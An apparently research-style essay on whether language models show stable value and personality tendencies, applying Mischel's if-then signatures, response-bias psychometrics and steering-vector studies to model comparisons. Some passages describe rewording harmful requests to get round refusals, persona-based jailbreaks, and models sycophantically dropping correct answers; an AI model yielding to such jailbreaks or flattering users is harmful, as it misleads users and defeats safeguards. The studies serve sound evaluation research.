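A model could be the warmest of three in every language and still not be the warmest when users ask about tax instead of asking for birthday speeches. An overall average can't rule this out. Psychologists who looked for traits in people's behaviour had the same problem, and in 1968 Walter Mischel argued that they were looking for the wrong kind of consistency.

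### Single acts and long averages

From the 1920s on, researchers assumed that a conscientious child would be more conscientious than other children nearly everywhere. To test this, they ranked people by their behavior in one situation, ranked them again in another, and correlated the two rankings. Mischel recalls in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004) that the correlations were low. In 1929, for instance, Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp. He used daily records of behavior, such as how much each boy talked at meals, and the average correlation between situations was only about .14. Fleeson reports in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that the studies Mischel reviewed in 1968 consistently found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4. The most talkative people at a party are therefore unlikely to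 be the most talkative in a seminar.

Many psychologists concluded that traits don't exist. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measurement. A boy may be quiet at lunch because he slept badly, and such accidents tend to cancel out when researchers average many acts. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If single observations correlate at r, then averages of k observations should correlate at

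R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With Newcomb's .14 and 21 situations, R = 2.94 / 3.80 ≈ .77. So a boy's average over 21 situations should predict his average over 21 similar ones rather well, although his behavior in one situation is a poor predictor of his behavior in the next.

Fleeson tested this in adults' daily lives. In studies of this kind, people carry a handheld computer for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, such as how extraverted it is. A typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about .9 with their averages in another. Some of that correlation may reflect steady habits in how people rate themselves, but Fleeson reports that other researchers found similar results with other measures of behaviour.

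Mischel accepts that averages are stable and useful, but he objects that averaging discards the pattern of when a person acts in a certain way. Suppose one man bullies his subordinates and flatters his boss, while another does the reverse. Their average aggression could be identical, but their colleagues wouldn't call them alike. In a later study at a summer camp for children with behaviour problems, Mischel and colleagues found that the children's rank order changed from one kind of situation to another, and that each child's pattern of changes was stable. For example, a child could be less aggressive than most when an adult told him off and more aggressive than most when other children approached him to play. Mischel calls such a pattern an "if … then …" signature.

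Whether the average or the signature matters more depends on the decision. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter from W. W. Norton, argues that calling someone friendly usually describes how they act over time, which is what people want to know about a future roommate or employee. A company that expects a million conversations with a model also has good reason to care about the average. For a user who asks about chest pain and gets one reply, it is more useful to know how the model handles chest pain.

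### How much depends on the model

On Deference vs. Caution, Sonnet 4.6 sits 0.14 standard deviations towards Deference, Opus 4.6 sits 0.09 in the same direction and Opus 4.7 sits 0.24 towards Caution. Because the three models supplied equal numbers of conversations, the share of the variance that lies between models is the average of the squared distances:

(0.14² + 0.09² + 0.24²) / 3 ≈ .028

So differences between models account for about 3 per cent of the variation on this axis. The table gives the same calculation for all three axes with published figures. For Warmth vs. Rigor, it uses the implied position of Opus 4.7. The last column assumes that each model's conversations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

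| Axis | Variance between models | Models furthest apart | Chance that one random conversation from each shows the expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | 2.8% | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 61% |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | 1.5% | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 58% |
| Depth vs. Brevity | 2.6% | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 60% |

If one conversation is drawn at random from each model, the Opus 4.7 conversation will therefore be more cautious than the Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the models were identical. The expected correlation between two random conversations with the same model, which is the kind of figure Mischel's critique relied on, is only about .03, well below Newcomb's .14.

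That comparison probably understates the model's effect a little. All three models come from one company and two are successive versions of the same product, so a more varied group would presumably differ more. Labelling errors also add variation unrelated to the model. If these errors made up half of the total variation, the model would account for nearly 6 per cent of the rest.

Epstein's reply applies in any case. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two sets of averages, each taken over about 310 conversations per model, should correlate at .9. Anthropic had about 103,000 conversations per model, so its averages are precise to about 0.003, while the gap between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 is 0.38.

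A precise average can still hide a signature. In the table of invented numbers below, Opus 4.7 is on average 0.38 more cautious than Sonnet 4.6 in both columns, and each topic has the same number of conversations.

| Topic | Gap if it is the same everywhere | Gap if it depends on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.38 | 1.20 |
| Money | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Writing | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Relationships | 0.38 | −0.20 |
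| Average | 0.38 | 0.38 |

If the last column were true, a charity that chose Opus 4.7 for a relationship helpline because of its cautious profile would get the less cautious model. Controlling for topic removes the effect a topic has on all the models alike but leaves any effect that differs between them, so it can't settle which column is right.

Anthropic has the data to test whether models keep the same profile across topics, since its labeller recorded the topic of every conversation. With 50 equally common topics, each model would have about 2,000 conversations per topic, and the gap between two models on a topic would have a standard error of about 0.03. Researchers could calculate the 50 gaps separately in each half of the data. If the same topics had large gaps in both halves, the models would have signatures in Mischel's sense, and one number per axis would be a poor summary of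 them.

Variation across situations needn't be a fault. Mischel argues that adaptive behaviour depends on telling situations apart. A model that gave as many warnings when writing a limerick as when answering a question about a drug interaction would be less useful, though more consistent. In the 2025 study, Huang and colleagues found that many of the values Claude expressed depended on the task, as a good assistant's values should to some extent.

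### Axes for conversations and axes for models

Even if the gaps between models were the same on every topic, the axes might be the wrong ones for describing models. Anthropic computed them from which labels occur together across conversations, and nearly all of the variation in those labels is between conversations with the same model.

Suppose warmth and rigor correlate at −.3 within every model, perhaps because a reply that spends three sentences on comfort has less room for corrections. Suppose also that better-trained models are both warmer and more rigorous, so that the correlation between the models' averages is a perfect +1. If 3 per cent of the variance in each value lies between models, the correlation across all conversations is

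.97 × (−.3) + .03 × 1 ≈ −.26

An analyst who saw only the −.26 would find an axis running from warmth to rigor. That axis would describe conversations correctly, but the analyst might conclude from it that warmer models are less rigorous, when they are in fact more rigorous. A developer might then make a model colder in the hope of making it more accurate.

Researchers have to analyse many models to find the dimensions along which models differ, just as lexical researchers rated many people. A comparison of only three models, such as Anthropic's, can reveal at most two independent patterns of difference.

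In the published figures, the three models differ mostly along one dimension. A principal component analysis of their positions on the three axes in the table attributes about 86 per cent of their differences to this dimension, which separates Opus 4.7, towards Caution and Depth, from the other two models. Most of the remaining 14 per cent is the difference in warmth between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

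### Fifty-six models take a personality test

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) examined what the differences between models consist of. They gave psychological tests to a larger group of 56 language models, 46 with open weights and 10 proprietary, and compared the answers with those of large human samples. The 29 tests comprised five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk preference, some of them questionnaires and others behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries.

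Many psychological questionnaires have reversed items, which let researchers separate a trait from a habit of answering. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who tends to pick high numbers will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues describe each answer with the equation

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias (a pull towards one end of the scale whatever the item says) and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one, so the trait pushes the two kinds of item in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction.

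Suppose a model answers a neuroticism scale that runs from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. Its answers average 4.0 on the ordinary items and 3.6 on the reversed ones. Half the difference between the averages gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

θ = 3 + ½(4.0 − 3.6) = 3.2

b = ½(4.0 + 3.6) − 3 = 0.8

The model scores barely above the midpoint on neuroticism, but it is strongly inclined to agree with items whichever way they are worded. A researcher who used only the ordinary items would score it at 4.0 and call it anxious, while one who used only the reversed items would reverse-score its 3.6 as 2.4 and call it calm.

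The same reasoning can be used to test a whole group. Respondents with high averages on ordinary items should have low averages on reversed items if the group differs mainly in the trait, and high averages on both if it differs mainly in bias. Across the five traits, the correlations between the two averages ran from −.69 to −.82 among 20,993 people and from +.61 to +.81 among the 56 models. Meyer and colleagues use the formula (1 + ρ)/2 to convert a correlation ρ into the share of variation due to bias, which gives 81 to 90 per cent for models and 9 to 16 per cent for people.

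Removing the five models that gave the same answer to every item left all the correlations positive, between .55 and .74. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than small ones. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, but still more biased than the average person.

Reliability was a poor guide to whether a test measured a trait. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96, which psychologists would ordinarily consider good. On balanced instruments, consistency was about zero and alpha was sometimes negative. Across the 29 instruments, consistency among the models' answers correlated at −.95 with the proportion of reversed items, compared with −.41 for people. Behavioural tasks were as vulnerable to response bias as questionnaires. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that tends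 to choose B will appear risk-seeking.

These results cast doubt on published Big Five scores for chatbots, but they don't establish that models have no dispositions, and Meyer and colleagues warn against that conclusion. The 81 to 90 per cent is a share of the differences between models, so even modest biases would produce a high figure if the models hardly differed in the trait. Many of the items, such as those about going to parties, also make little sense for a language model. And each model answered only once, in its default state, with the randomness in its output turned off.

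### What this means for mined labels

The headline figure doesn't apply to value labels, because Claude never rated itself on a scale in Anthropic's studies. A preference for high numbers or for the letter B can't affect its reply to a user who asks whether to take a new job.

A labeller that marks values more readily in longer replies has something like a response bias. Anthropic's list of 339 values has no systematic set of reversed items that could be used to detect it.

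The axes offer some protection against the effect of reply length, because a conversation's position on Deference vs. Caution depends on the balance between two groups of labels. If long replies get equally many extra labels from both groups, the additions roughly cancel. But the additions may well be unequal, since a longer reply has more room for warnings but doesn't necessarily accommodate the user more. The Depth vs. Brevity axis comes close to measuring length itself.

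Researchers could pair labels with reversed versions. The labeller would look for "passes over a risk that a careful adviser would mention" as well as "points out risks", and for "overrides the user's preferences" as well as "respects the user's preferences". If a model scored high on both labels in a pair, then by the arithmetic above, much of its score would come from the labeller's readiness to say yes. Good opposites would be harder to write for values such as playfulness, because the opposite of joking is mostly not joking.

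Meyer and colleagues also found that response biases were stable, especially within one kind of instrument. A value profile that stays the same from one fortnight to the next could likewise reflect a stable bias in the labeller.

Changing the format is a harder test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of ranking ten of Schwartz's values in eight open-weight models. One used questionnaires, and the other used the probability each model assigned to various replies to real users' queries, after people had established which values the replies reflected. The rankings from two versions of the questionnaire correlated at .74 on average, but each correlated with the ranking from replies at only about .3. For people, questionnaire scores did help predict which of the replies they said resembled their own thinking, so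 a mismatch between the two sets of materials can't fully explain the models' weak result.

### One model in four roles

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Mischel's question on language models. Liu and colleagues wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as organisation, financial risk, obedience and modesty. Each scenario offers two courses of action that represent opposite ends of one pattern. In one, six bags of groceries are scattered across the kitchen counter and floor, and the model can sort everything now or leave it in the bags and take things out as needed. They tried to make both options equally sensible, so that a model couldn't just choose the one that sounded more virtuous.

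Each scenario puts the model in one of four roles, which Liu and colleagues call registers. The model says what it would do itself, advises someone on an everyday matter, recommends a strategy for a task, or carries out the task. A model's profile is the set of percentages, one for each pattern, of scenarios in which it chooses the high end.

Within a role, the profiles were very stable. When Liu and colleagues split the scenarios in half, the two resulting profiles correlated at .93 on average. Across roles, the average correlation was .76, ranging from .37 to .97. Little of the drop can be noise, because with reliability that high, a profile that was truly the same in every role would have produced correlations well above .9.

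| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the scenarios, same role | correlation of .93 |
| Everyday advice and advice on tasks | correlation of .89 |
| First-person choices and carrying out tasks | correlation of .63 |
| All pairs of roles | correlation of .76 |
| Typical range of one pattern across the four roles | 23.4 percentage points |
| Behaviour and the model's answers to questionnaires | average gap of 22.7 percentage points |

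Scores from the scenarios differed from self-reports by at least 40 points in a fifth of the cases. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, which appeared often in models' questionnaire answers but less in their responses to the scenarios.

The correlation of .76 is not directly comparable to Mischel's .3, because Mischel's measures how consistently many people rank on one trait across two situations, while Liu and colleagues' measures how consistently 20 patterns rank within one model. If nearly all models often choose fairness and rarely choose ethical risks, their profiles will look alike in every role, even if no model keeps its place relative to the others. To apply Mischel's test, researchers would take one pattern at a time and check, for example, whether the model that is most careful with money as an adviser is also the most careful when it carries out the task. This comparison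 included nine models, which is rather few for such a test.

For mined taxonomies, the results for specific pairs of roles are more informative than the average. Claude.ai conversations that pass a filter for subjective questions probably contain a lot of advice. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a profile from one kind of advice would carry over well to another, but less well to work that the model does itself. They studied fairly small open-weight models, of up to 70 billion parameters, so the drop may be larger or smaller for Claude.

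### Directions inside a model

If a tendency does persist across roles, something in the model presumably carries it. The leading candidates are directions in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Researchers collect activations from examples that show a trait and from examples that show its opposite, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is itself a list of numbers, v, that points from one kind of example towards the other. To steer the model, they add a multiple of it to the activations h while the model is working:

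h′ = h + c·v

A positive c should strengthen the trait and a negative c should weaken it. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found such directions for sycophancy, malice and a tendency to hallucinate. Chen and colleagues called them persona vectors and used them to monitor and change the traits.

Liu and colleagues built steering directions for their 20 patterns and tested them on scenarios they had held back. Seven models chose the option favoured by a direction 21.3 per cent of the time without steering, 82.7 per cent when steered along the direction, and 9.6 per cent when steered the opposite way. The researchers built the directions only from first-person scenarios, but the effect was nearly as large when the model was carrying out a task. So the same internal change can shift behaviour in all four roles, even though the unsteered models behaved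 rather differently from role to role.

Liu and colleagues built one set of directions from final answers and another from short rationales that explain why each option is attractive, and the two sets had different effects. Both could make a model choose to leave groceries in their bags, but the model's stated reason was that this felt more spontaneous and flexible with the direction from rationales, and that it wasn't in the mood to unpack with the direction from answers. Only the first reason expressed the intended trait, while the second looked more like laziness. Across the 20 patterns, the two kinds of direction were only weakly aligned. A value label that records just the outcome could miss this difference, because "flexibility" and "indifference" can lead to the same choice.

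A more general candidate is the Assistant Axis. Researchers working with Anthropic prompted three open-weight models to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the activations for each. The activations varied most along this axis, which runs from characters like a consultant or analyst to characters like a hermit or leviathan. Pushing a model towards the assistant end made it harder to draw into role-play, while pushing it away led some models to invent human names and careers for themselves. The axis looked very similar in versions of the models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

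Models also moved along this axis without steering, by an amount that depended on the kind of conversation. In thousands of simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of their own nature. Limiting the drift roughly halved harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks without reducing the models' abilities.

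This makes a lasting cause harder to find, because the internal state that shapes a model's manner can change during a conversation. It could also explain Mischel's signatures, if a situation moves the model to a different place on the axis and so changes its behaviour. If Claude has something similar, an average over all conversations combines replies from rather different states.

### What a direction would have to show

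Nobody has yet published a direction for any of Anthropic's four value axes. The causal account of validity requires an attribute to produce the scores that measure it, so under that account such a direction would be the most relevant evidence. Finding one that changes the labels would still not be enough to establish validity.

A model's internal features might respond only to vocabulary, as a labeller might. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) tested for this in a model with 8 billion parameters. They looked for features that were active when the model read about, say, conscientious behaviour and inactive when it read about careless behaviour in the same situation. They then reworded all the examples without changing their meaning. Before the rewording, the conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of 500 conscientious examples and 31 of 500 careless ones.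 Afterwards, the counts were 349 and 20. The neuroticism feature was less consistent, and the difference between its two counts fell from 274 to 151. All five features passed the study's cut-off, though openness passed only narrowly.

So at least some features track more than particular words. But recognising conscientiousness in a text is different from being conscientious. More relevantly, Zhang and colleagues report that turning the features up or down also shifted the model's own responses in a separate set of situations.

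Suppose Anthropic's engineers wanted to know whether Opus 4.7 has a tendency that deserves the name "caution". They could look for a direction in the model's activations by contrasting cases where it stops to check something with cases where it carries on. This calculation would use no value labels, so the labeller's vocabulary couldn't produce the result. The engineers would then check whether the direction is more active in ordinary conversations that the labeller marks as cautious. This step is easy to neglect because steering is more dramatic, but steering with a large push along the direction shows only that the direction can change behaviour. The model's everyday caution might come from something else. To test this, the engineers could remove the direction's contribution, which should make warnings rarer if the direction normally causes them.

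The direction should also affect caution more than it affects other things. Caution and Depth separate the three Claude models in almost the same way, so comparing those two is most useful. If pushing along the caution direction raised Depth labels just as much, even in replies of the same length, the taxonomy would have two names for one tendency. If it raised Caution but did not change Depth, the similarity between the two axes would probably be an accident of having only three models.

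Explaining the difference between models is harder because two networks don't share a coordinate system, so their activations can't be compared directly. Engineers could instead push Opus 4.7 back along its caution direction until its average on the axis matched Sonnet 4.6's. If the gap then closed in each of medicine, money and relationships, one tendency would explain it. If the averages matched but Opus 4.7 was still more cautious than Sonnet 4.6 about medicine and less cautious about money, the models would have different signatures that the single score doesn't capture.

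A similar experiment could test whether Warmth and Rigor are opposed in the model itself. If every attempt to make the model warmer also made it miss errors in users' work, the trade-off would be a property of the model. If engineers could make it warmer and it still caught every error, the opposition would have to come from the conversations or the labeller.

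## Do the categories predict what models choose?

If the mined values describe real tendencies, a model's values should help predict its choices in cases that weren't used to measure those values. Anyone can test this by giving a model choices and recording what it does, whereas only Anthropic can look for a caution direction inside Opus 4.7.

### Two values, one answer

One large study has tested the 2025 vocabulary on models from several companies. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 labels. For each pair, a language model wrote a user's question that forced a trade-off between the two values. For "task adherence" and "business optimization", the user faces a board in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT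 costs. The models also wrote versions of each question that leaned heavily towards one value. This produced more than 410,000 usable questions, about 300,000 of them different enough to draw different answers.

Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus wrote seven sample strategies for each value, ranging from 0 (extreme opposition to the value) to 6 (extreme favour). A grading model then matched each answer to the nearest strategy. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 questions. On more than 70,000, the differences were much wider, with some models favouring a value that others opposed.

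The models also differed by company. Claude 4 Opus wrote free-form descriptions of the values that distinguished each model's answer, and software matched these descriptions to the 26 mid-level categories of the 2025 taxonomy. Claude models showed "ethical responsibility" more often than the others did, and OpenAI's models more often showed "efficiency and resource optimization". So categories mined from Claude's conversations can distinguish models that had no part in producing them.

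The grader's instructions named the model behind each answer, a flaw that would have been easy to avoid. A grader trained on text about Grok's reputation may score Grok's answers to match it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the judges were mainly Claude models.

One result goes beyond value words. Three models from different companies judged whether answers by the five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Where the value scores differed most, all five answers were non-compliant or doubtful on 9.7 per cent of questions, compared with 0.7 per cent where the scores differed least. The graders were judging compliance rather than values and had trouble with the same questions, so the value scores must reflect something real about those questions. But this result identifies hard questions, and predicting what each model will do requires a different analysis.

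### Ranking three thousand values

Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, attempted that forecast. Their study is an informal post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and they call it an interim note. They took 43,960 of the questions on which the twelve models disagreed strongly, covering 3,302 of the values, and treated each question as a contest between its two values. For each model, they then ranked the values with a Bradley–Terry model, a method that works much like chess ratings. Every value gets a strength, θ, and the probability that value A beats value B depends only on the difference:

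P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

For GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" has a strength of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" a strength of −0.02. The difference is 1.73, so the probability that GPT-4.1-mini favours dramatic craft is 1 / (1 + e^−1.73) ≈ .85. For Grok-4, the two strengths differ by 7.10, which makes its choice practically certain. These figures apply to a neutrally worded question. When the wording favours one value, an extra term in the statistical model shifts the odds.

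Hua and colleagues tested the rankings by hiding a random tenth of the questions, fitting the strengths to the rest and predicting the hidden contests. They did this 50 times for each model. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were right 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9 per cent for GPT-4o, 62.6 per cent for o3 and 62.4 per cent for o4-mini.

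The higher figures are impressive given that each value appears in only about 27 questions on average. Something about Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly carries over from one question to the next, but it may be much simpler than a ranking of 3,302 values. Zhang and colleagues found that these two models were most often the furthest from the rest, for opposite reasons. Grok 4 tends to comply with requests that other models refuse, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10 per cent of the requests in the high-disagreement set. Hua and colleagues also report that Claude's and Grok's rankings are negatively correlated.

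A single tendency to comply or refuse could produce much of this pattern. A model that refuses most provocative requests will seem to prefer "narrative restraint" to "dramatic craft", and caution to boldness in nearly any other pair. Researchers could test this by asking readers which value in each pair a refusal would favour, then using those judgements and the model's overall refusal rate to predict its choices. If these predictions were as accurate as the ranking's, the 3,302 strengths would mostly reflect the model's tendency to comply or refuse.

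Fifty per cent is also a low baseline, because some labels, such as "ethical negligence" and "manipulation", are plainly bad, and anyone could guess that most models will oppose them. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks both near the bottom. A fairer comparison would predict each model's contests from a ranking fitted to the other eleven models. The negative correlation between Claude and Grok suggests that a shared ranking would predict at least one of them badly, so this comparison might well favour Hua and colleagues.

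Hua and colleagues also tested the rankings with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model holds a long conversation with the model under test and a grader scores the transcript. They chose the four models whose contests the rankings had predicted well. Claude Opus 4.5 picked twenty pairs of values, mostly with large predicted differences, and Petri ran four conversations per pair. Within each model, the value with the higher strength tended to get the higher score. The match was weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, whose values were closer in strength. The rankings correctly predicted which of two models would favour a value more for some pairs of models but not for others.

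This version of the test is easy because the models are predictable and the pairs are lopsided. It also has only twenty pairs, so a ranking that got 15 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent.

In the last experiment, Hua and colleagues wrote ten requests that a model might or might not refuse, then reworded them to include a value that a given model ranked highly. One request was for reasons why women are terrible drivers. For Grok-4, which ranks "academic excellence" highly, the reworded version added that the user had just come from a calculus final and expected to ace it. Overall, the rewording did not make refusals rarer, either on these requests or on a larger set that Claude wrote. Grok-4 did comply more often with Claude's reworded versions, but that may be chance.

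Hua and colleagues suggest that training may give models something like firm rules about refusals, which override other values. Alternatively, the test may have measured the wrong thing, since a teacher who cares about academic excellence has no reason to indulge a rude student who is good at calculus. The failure is better evidence about this way of getting round refusals than about the rankings.

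A larger problem with all the positive results is that language models scored both the answers that produced the rankings and the outcomes that the rankings predicted. In the Petri test, the grader even used value descriptions that Claude had written after seeing example questions from the original dataset. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, predictor and outcome share a method. If graders treat every flamboyant sentence as "dramatic craft", they will do so in both places, and the prediction will succeed even if the model has no deeper preference for drama over restraint.

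### What models declare and what they do

Other researchers have compared models' answers about their values with what the models do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write ten possible actions for each, one for every value in Schwartz's list. In one request, a separated parent has just learned that their three-year-old son will spend a day with the father's new partner, who is having a bouncy castle. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and concentrating on the boy's enjoyment. Ten models and 47 people chose among four actions at a time and also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. Questionnaire scores and choices correlated at .32 for the models and .41 for the people, so by this measure the models were not much less consistent than the people.

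The choices barely distinguished one model from another. For every pair of models, the rates at which they chose the ten values correlated at .99 or above, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −.79 to .98. Some of that contrast comes from the amount of data, since each person saw a given value about 43 times and most of the models saw it 6,000 times. Even so, on everyday dilemmas like these, you could hardly tell from a profile of ten broad values which model was giving the advice. Zhang and colleagues found large differences because they looked for them and kept the questions that divided the models. If value profiles help predict what models choose, they probably do so on contentious requests.

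*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) had models write their own replies instead of picking from a list. In each of 4,941 situations, GPT-4o first chose whether advice to the user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote the advice, and a labelling model recorded which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. Three other models did the same for a tenth of the situations. The study measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well the advice matches each of the three possible choices, with 1 as a perfect match. On the shared tenth, the four models scored between .44 and .48, compared with about .30 for random choices. Three of the four scored slightly lower when they reasoned in writing before giving the advice.

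The comparison itself creates some of that mismatch. If a model says that kindness should be encouraged and then gives two sentences of practical advice in which the labeller finds no kindness, the scoring treats the advice as neutral and counts it as a failure, though few people would call that breaking a promise. The labeller is also imperfect, with a kappa of about .62 against human annotators.

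*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) uses outcomes that depend much less on anyone's reading of a text. Twelve models filled in questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-control. They then did tasks from psychology, such as deciding how many cards to turn over when some carry penalties, or answering a moral dilemma again after hearing that the user disagrees. About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Instructions to be agreeable made the models describe themselves as far more agreeable, but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

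Han and colleagues found that the links between how models describe themselves and what they do varied across tasks and model families, so nobody could rely on them for prediction. A consistent link might have been useful even if it ran against the human pattern, for example if models that call themselves conscientious reliably took more risks.

All three studies start from a model's description of itself, and they give good reason to distrust such descriptions. They provide much less evidence about whether a model's conduct in one setting predicts its conduct in another. The limited evidence on that point is mildly encouraging. When Huang, Qin and colleagues reworded their instructions, the models' questionnaire scores shifted by 9.3 per cent on average but their choices by only 2.5 per cent.

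Mined labels mix stated values with conduct. A labeller may write "honesty" because the model said it wanted to be honest, which resembles a questionnaire answer, or because the model told a user about a mistake in their work. Researchers could label the same conversations twice, once with the main instructions from Anthropic's 2025 study and once with the stricter ones, which count only stated values, and see which labels better predict what the models do in separate tasks. If stated values predicted this as poorly as questionnaires do, a taxonomy meant for forecasting could leave them out.

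### Outcomes that nobody has to interpret

Consistent choices within one kind of question may not predict a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as those for different countries or animals, and researchers fitted a preference scale to the choices. The scale predicted choices not used to fit it with 94.4 per cent accuracy, better than any of the value rankings. But the paper's main finding is a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

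*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether preferences estimated from models' answers predict their choices in games. It estimated how much weight models gave to their own payoff, a partner's payoff, equality and the environment, then used the estimates to predict the final round of each game. The final round is a clean test because models have no later round to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models made for themselves. For the partner and the environment, the size and direction of the error depended on the game and the model.

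*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a more successful prediction. Models were told to send cryptocurrency to various recipients through a tool that always returned an error, and a computer could count how many times each model tried before giving up. The number of attempts correlated with how much the model said it liked the recipient, at .62 for Claude Opus 4.8, .50 for GPT-5.5 and .42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a model's statements can predict its conduct fairly well, at least when both concern the same recipient. Predicting how a model will play a card game from whether it says it is agreeable requires a larger inference.

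No one seems to have tested whether the mined labels predict what models choose, though it would be simple enough. A study could check whether a model whose replies often show "environmental responsibility" tries harder to get a payment through to a conservation charity than a model whose replies seldom do.

### Tests that need no right answer

Nobody knows how cautious a model should be, so researchers can't score its caution against a correct answer. Economists have a similar problem when they ask what clean rivers are worth, because clean rivers have no market price. They check whether people's answers change as they should when the question changes. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied this approach to six models, using a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up that would add between $20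 and $3,000 a year to the household's taxes.

The survey cast the model as an adviser because this makes inconsistent answers easier to interpret. People who answer inconsistently may just be tired, but an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers everything another does and more has made a mistake. One clean-up plan in the survey included all of another, and the models almost never recommended paying less for the larger plan. A second version compared cleaning up the household's own river basin with cleaning up a region about 25 times larger that included it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put a lower value on cleaning up the larger region in five of eight comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did not make this error in any comparison that could be scored.

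A model can also avoid errors by ignoring the question. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the cost was $3,000 a year, so those answers couldn't be used to test the effect of size. Passing every test also doesn't make an answer right. Sonnet 5's values for the clean-ups were about four times those of the people in the original survey, and Terra's were about six times as high.

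MINT Research found inconsistent choices in stranger comparisons. Models chose between saving one alligator from death and increasing amounts of some other good, such as human happiness. A larger amount should never be less attractive than a smaller one, but on average only 59.5 per cent of the models' rankings followed this order. In the example it gives, the model made each choice only 20 times, so some reversals will occur by chance when neighbouring amounts are almost equally attractive. The true figure may therefore be somewhat higher.

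Several of these tests would work on mined categories, as in the table below.

| What changes | Example | What a coherent model should do |
|---|---|---|
| The amount at stake | A user plans to put a week's pay, or their life savings, into one company | Warn about the savings at least as often |
| A part becomes a whole | A business plan has one serious fault, or the same fault and another | Criticise the second plan at least as much |
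| The cost of a value | A user wants to make their own decision, and a mistake would cost $10 or $100,000 | Defer no more readily as the cost rises |
| The pairing | Honesty competes with kindness, kindness with brevity, and brevity with honesty | Avoid going round in a circle |

Conversation logs rarely contain two requests that differ in only one respect, so researchers would have to write the pairs themselves. They would also have to check the labeller, which might be more likely to mark "caution" when the user's message mentions "life savings", even if the model gave both users the same mild warning. Researchers could test for this by pasting one fixed reply under both messages, since any change in the labels would then come from the labeller.

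The last row also tests an assumption behind the value rankings. A Bradley–Terry model requires that if honesty beats kindness and kindness beats brevity, honesty beats brevity. If brevity beats honesty instead, the AI model may be incoherent, or its priorities may depend on the situation, as Mischel would expect. In either case, a single list of strengths would misdescribe its priorities.

There is less to test in other categories, because nobody has a theory of how much more playful a reply should be when a joke is twice as good, or a principle for deciding where a model's average should fall between Warmth and Rigor.

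### What a strong test would contain

A coherent value score could still be useless for prediction, or could predict only what everyone already knew. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) show how easily a score can predict only the obvious. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways under many conditions. In the sycophancy test, for instance, each condition was an academic subject, and they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Across nine such tests, they compared ways of predicting which conditions would produce the behaviour most often.

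| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's description of what it would do | .04 |
| The choice put to the model as a conflict between its stated values | .09 |
| The model's forecast after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| Another model's forecast from a record of the first one's behaviour | .28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | .53 |

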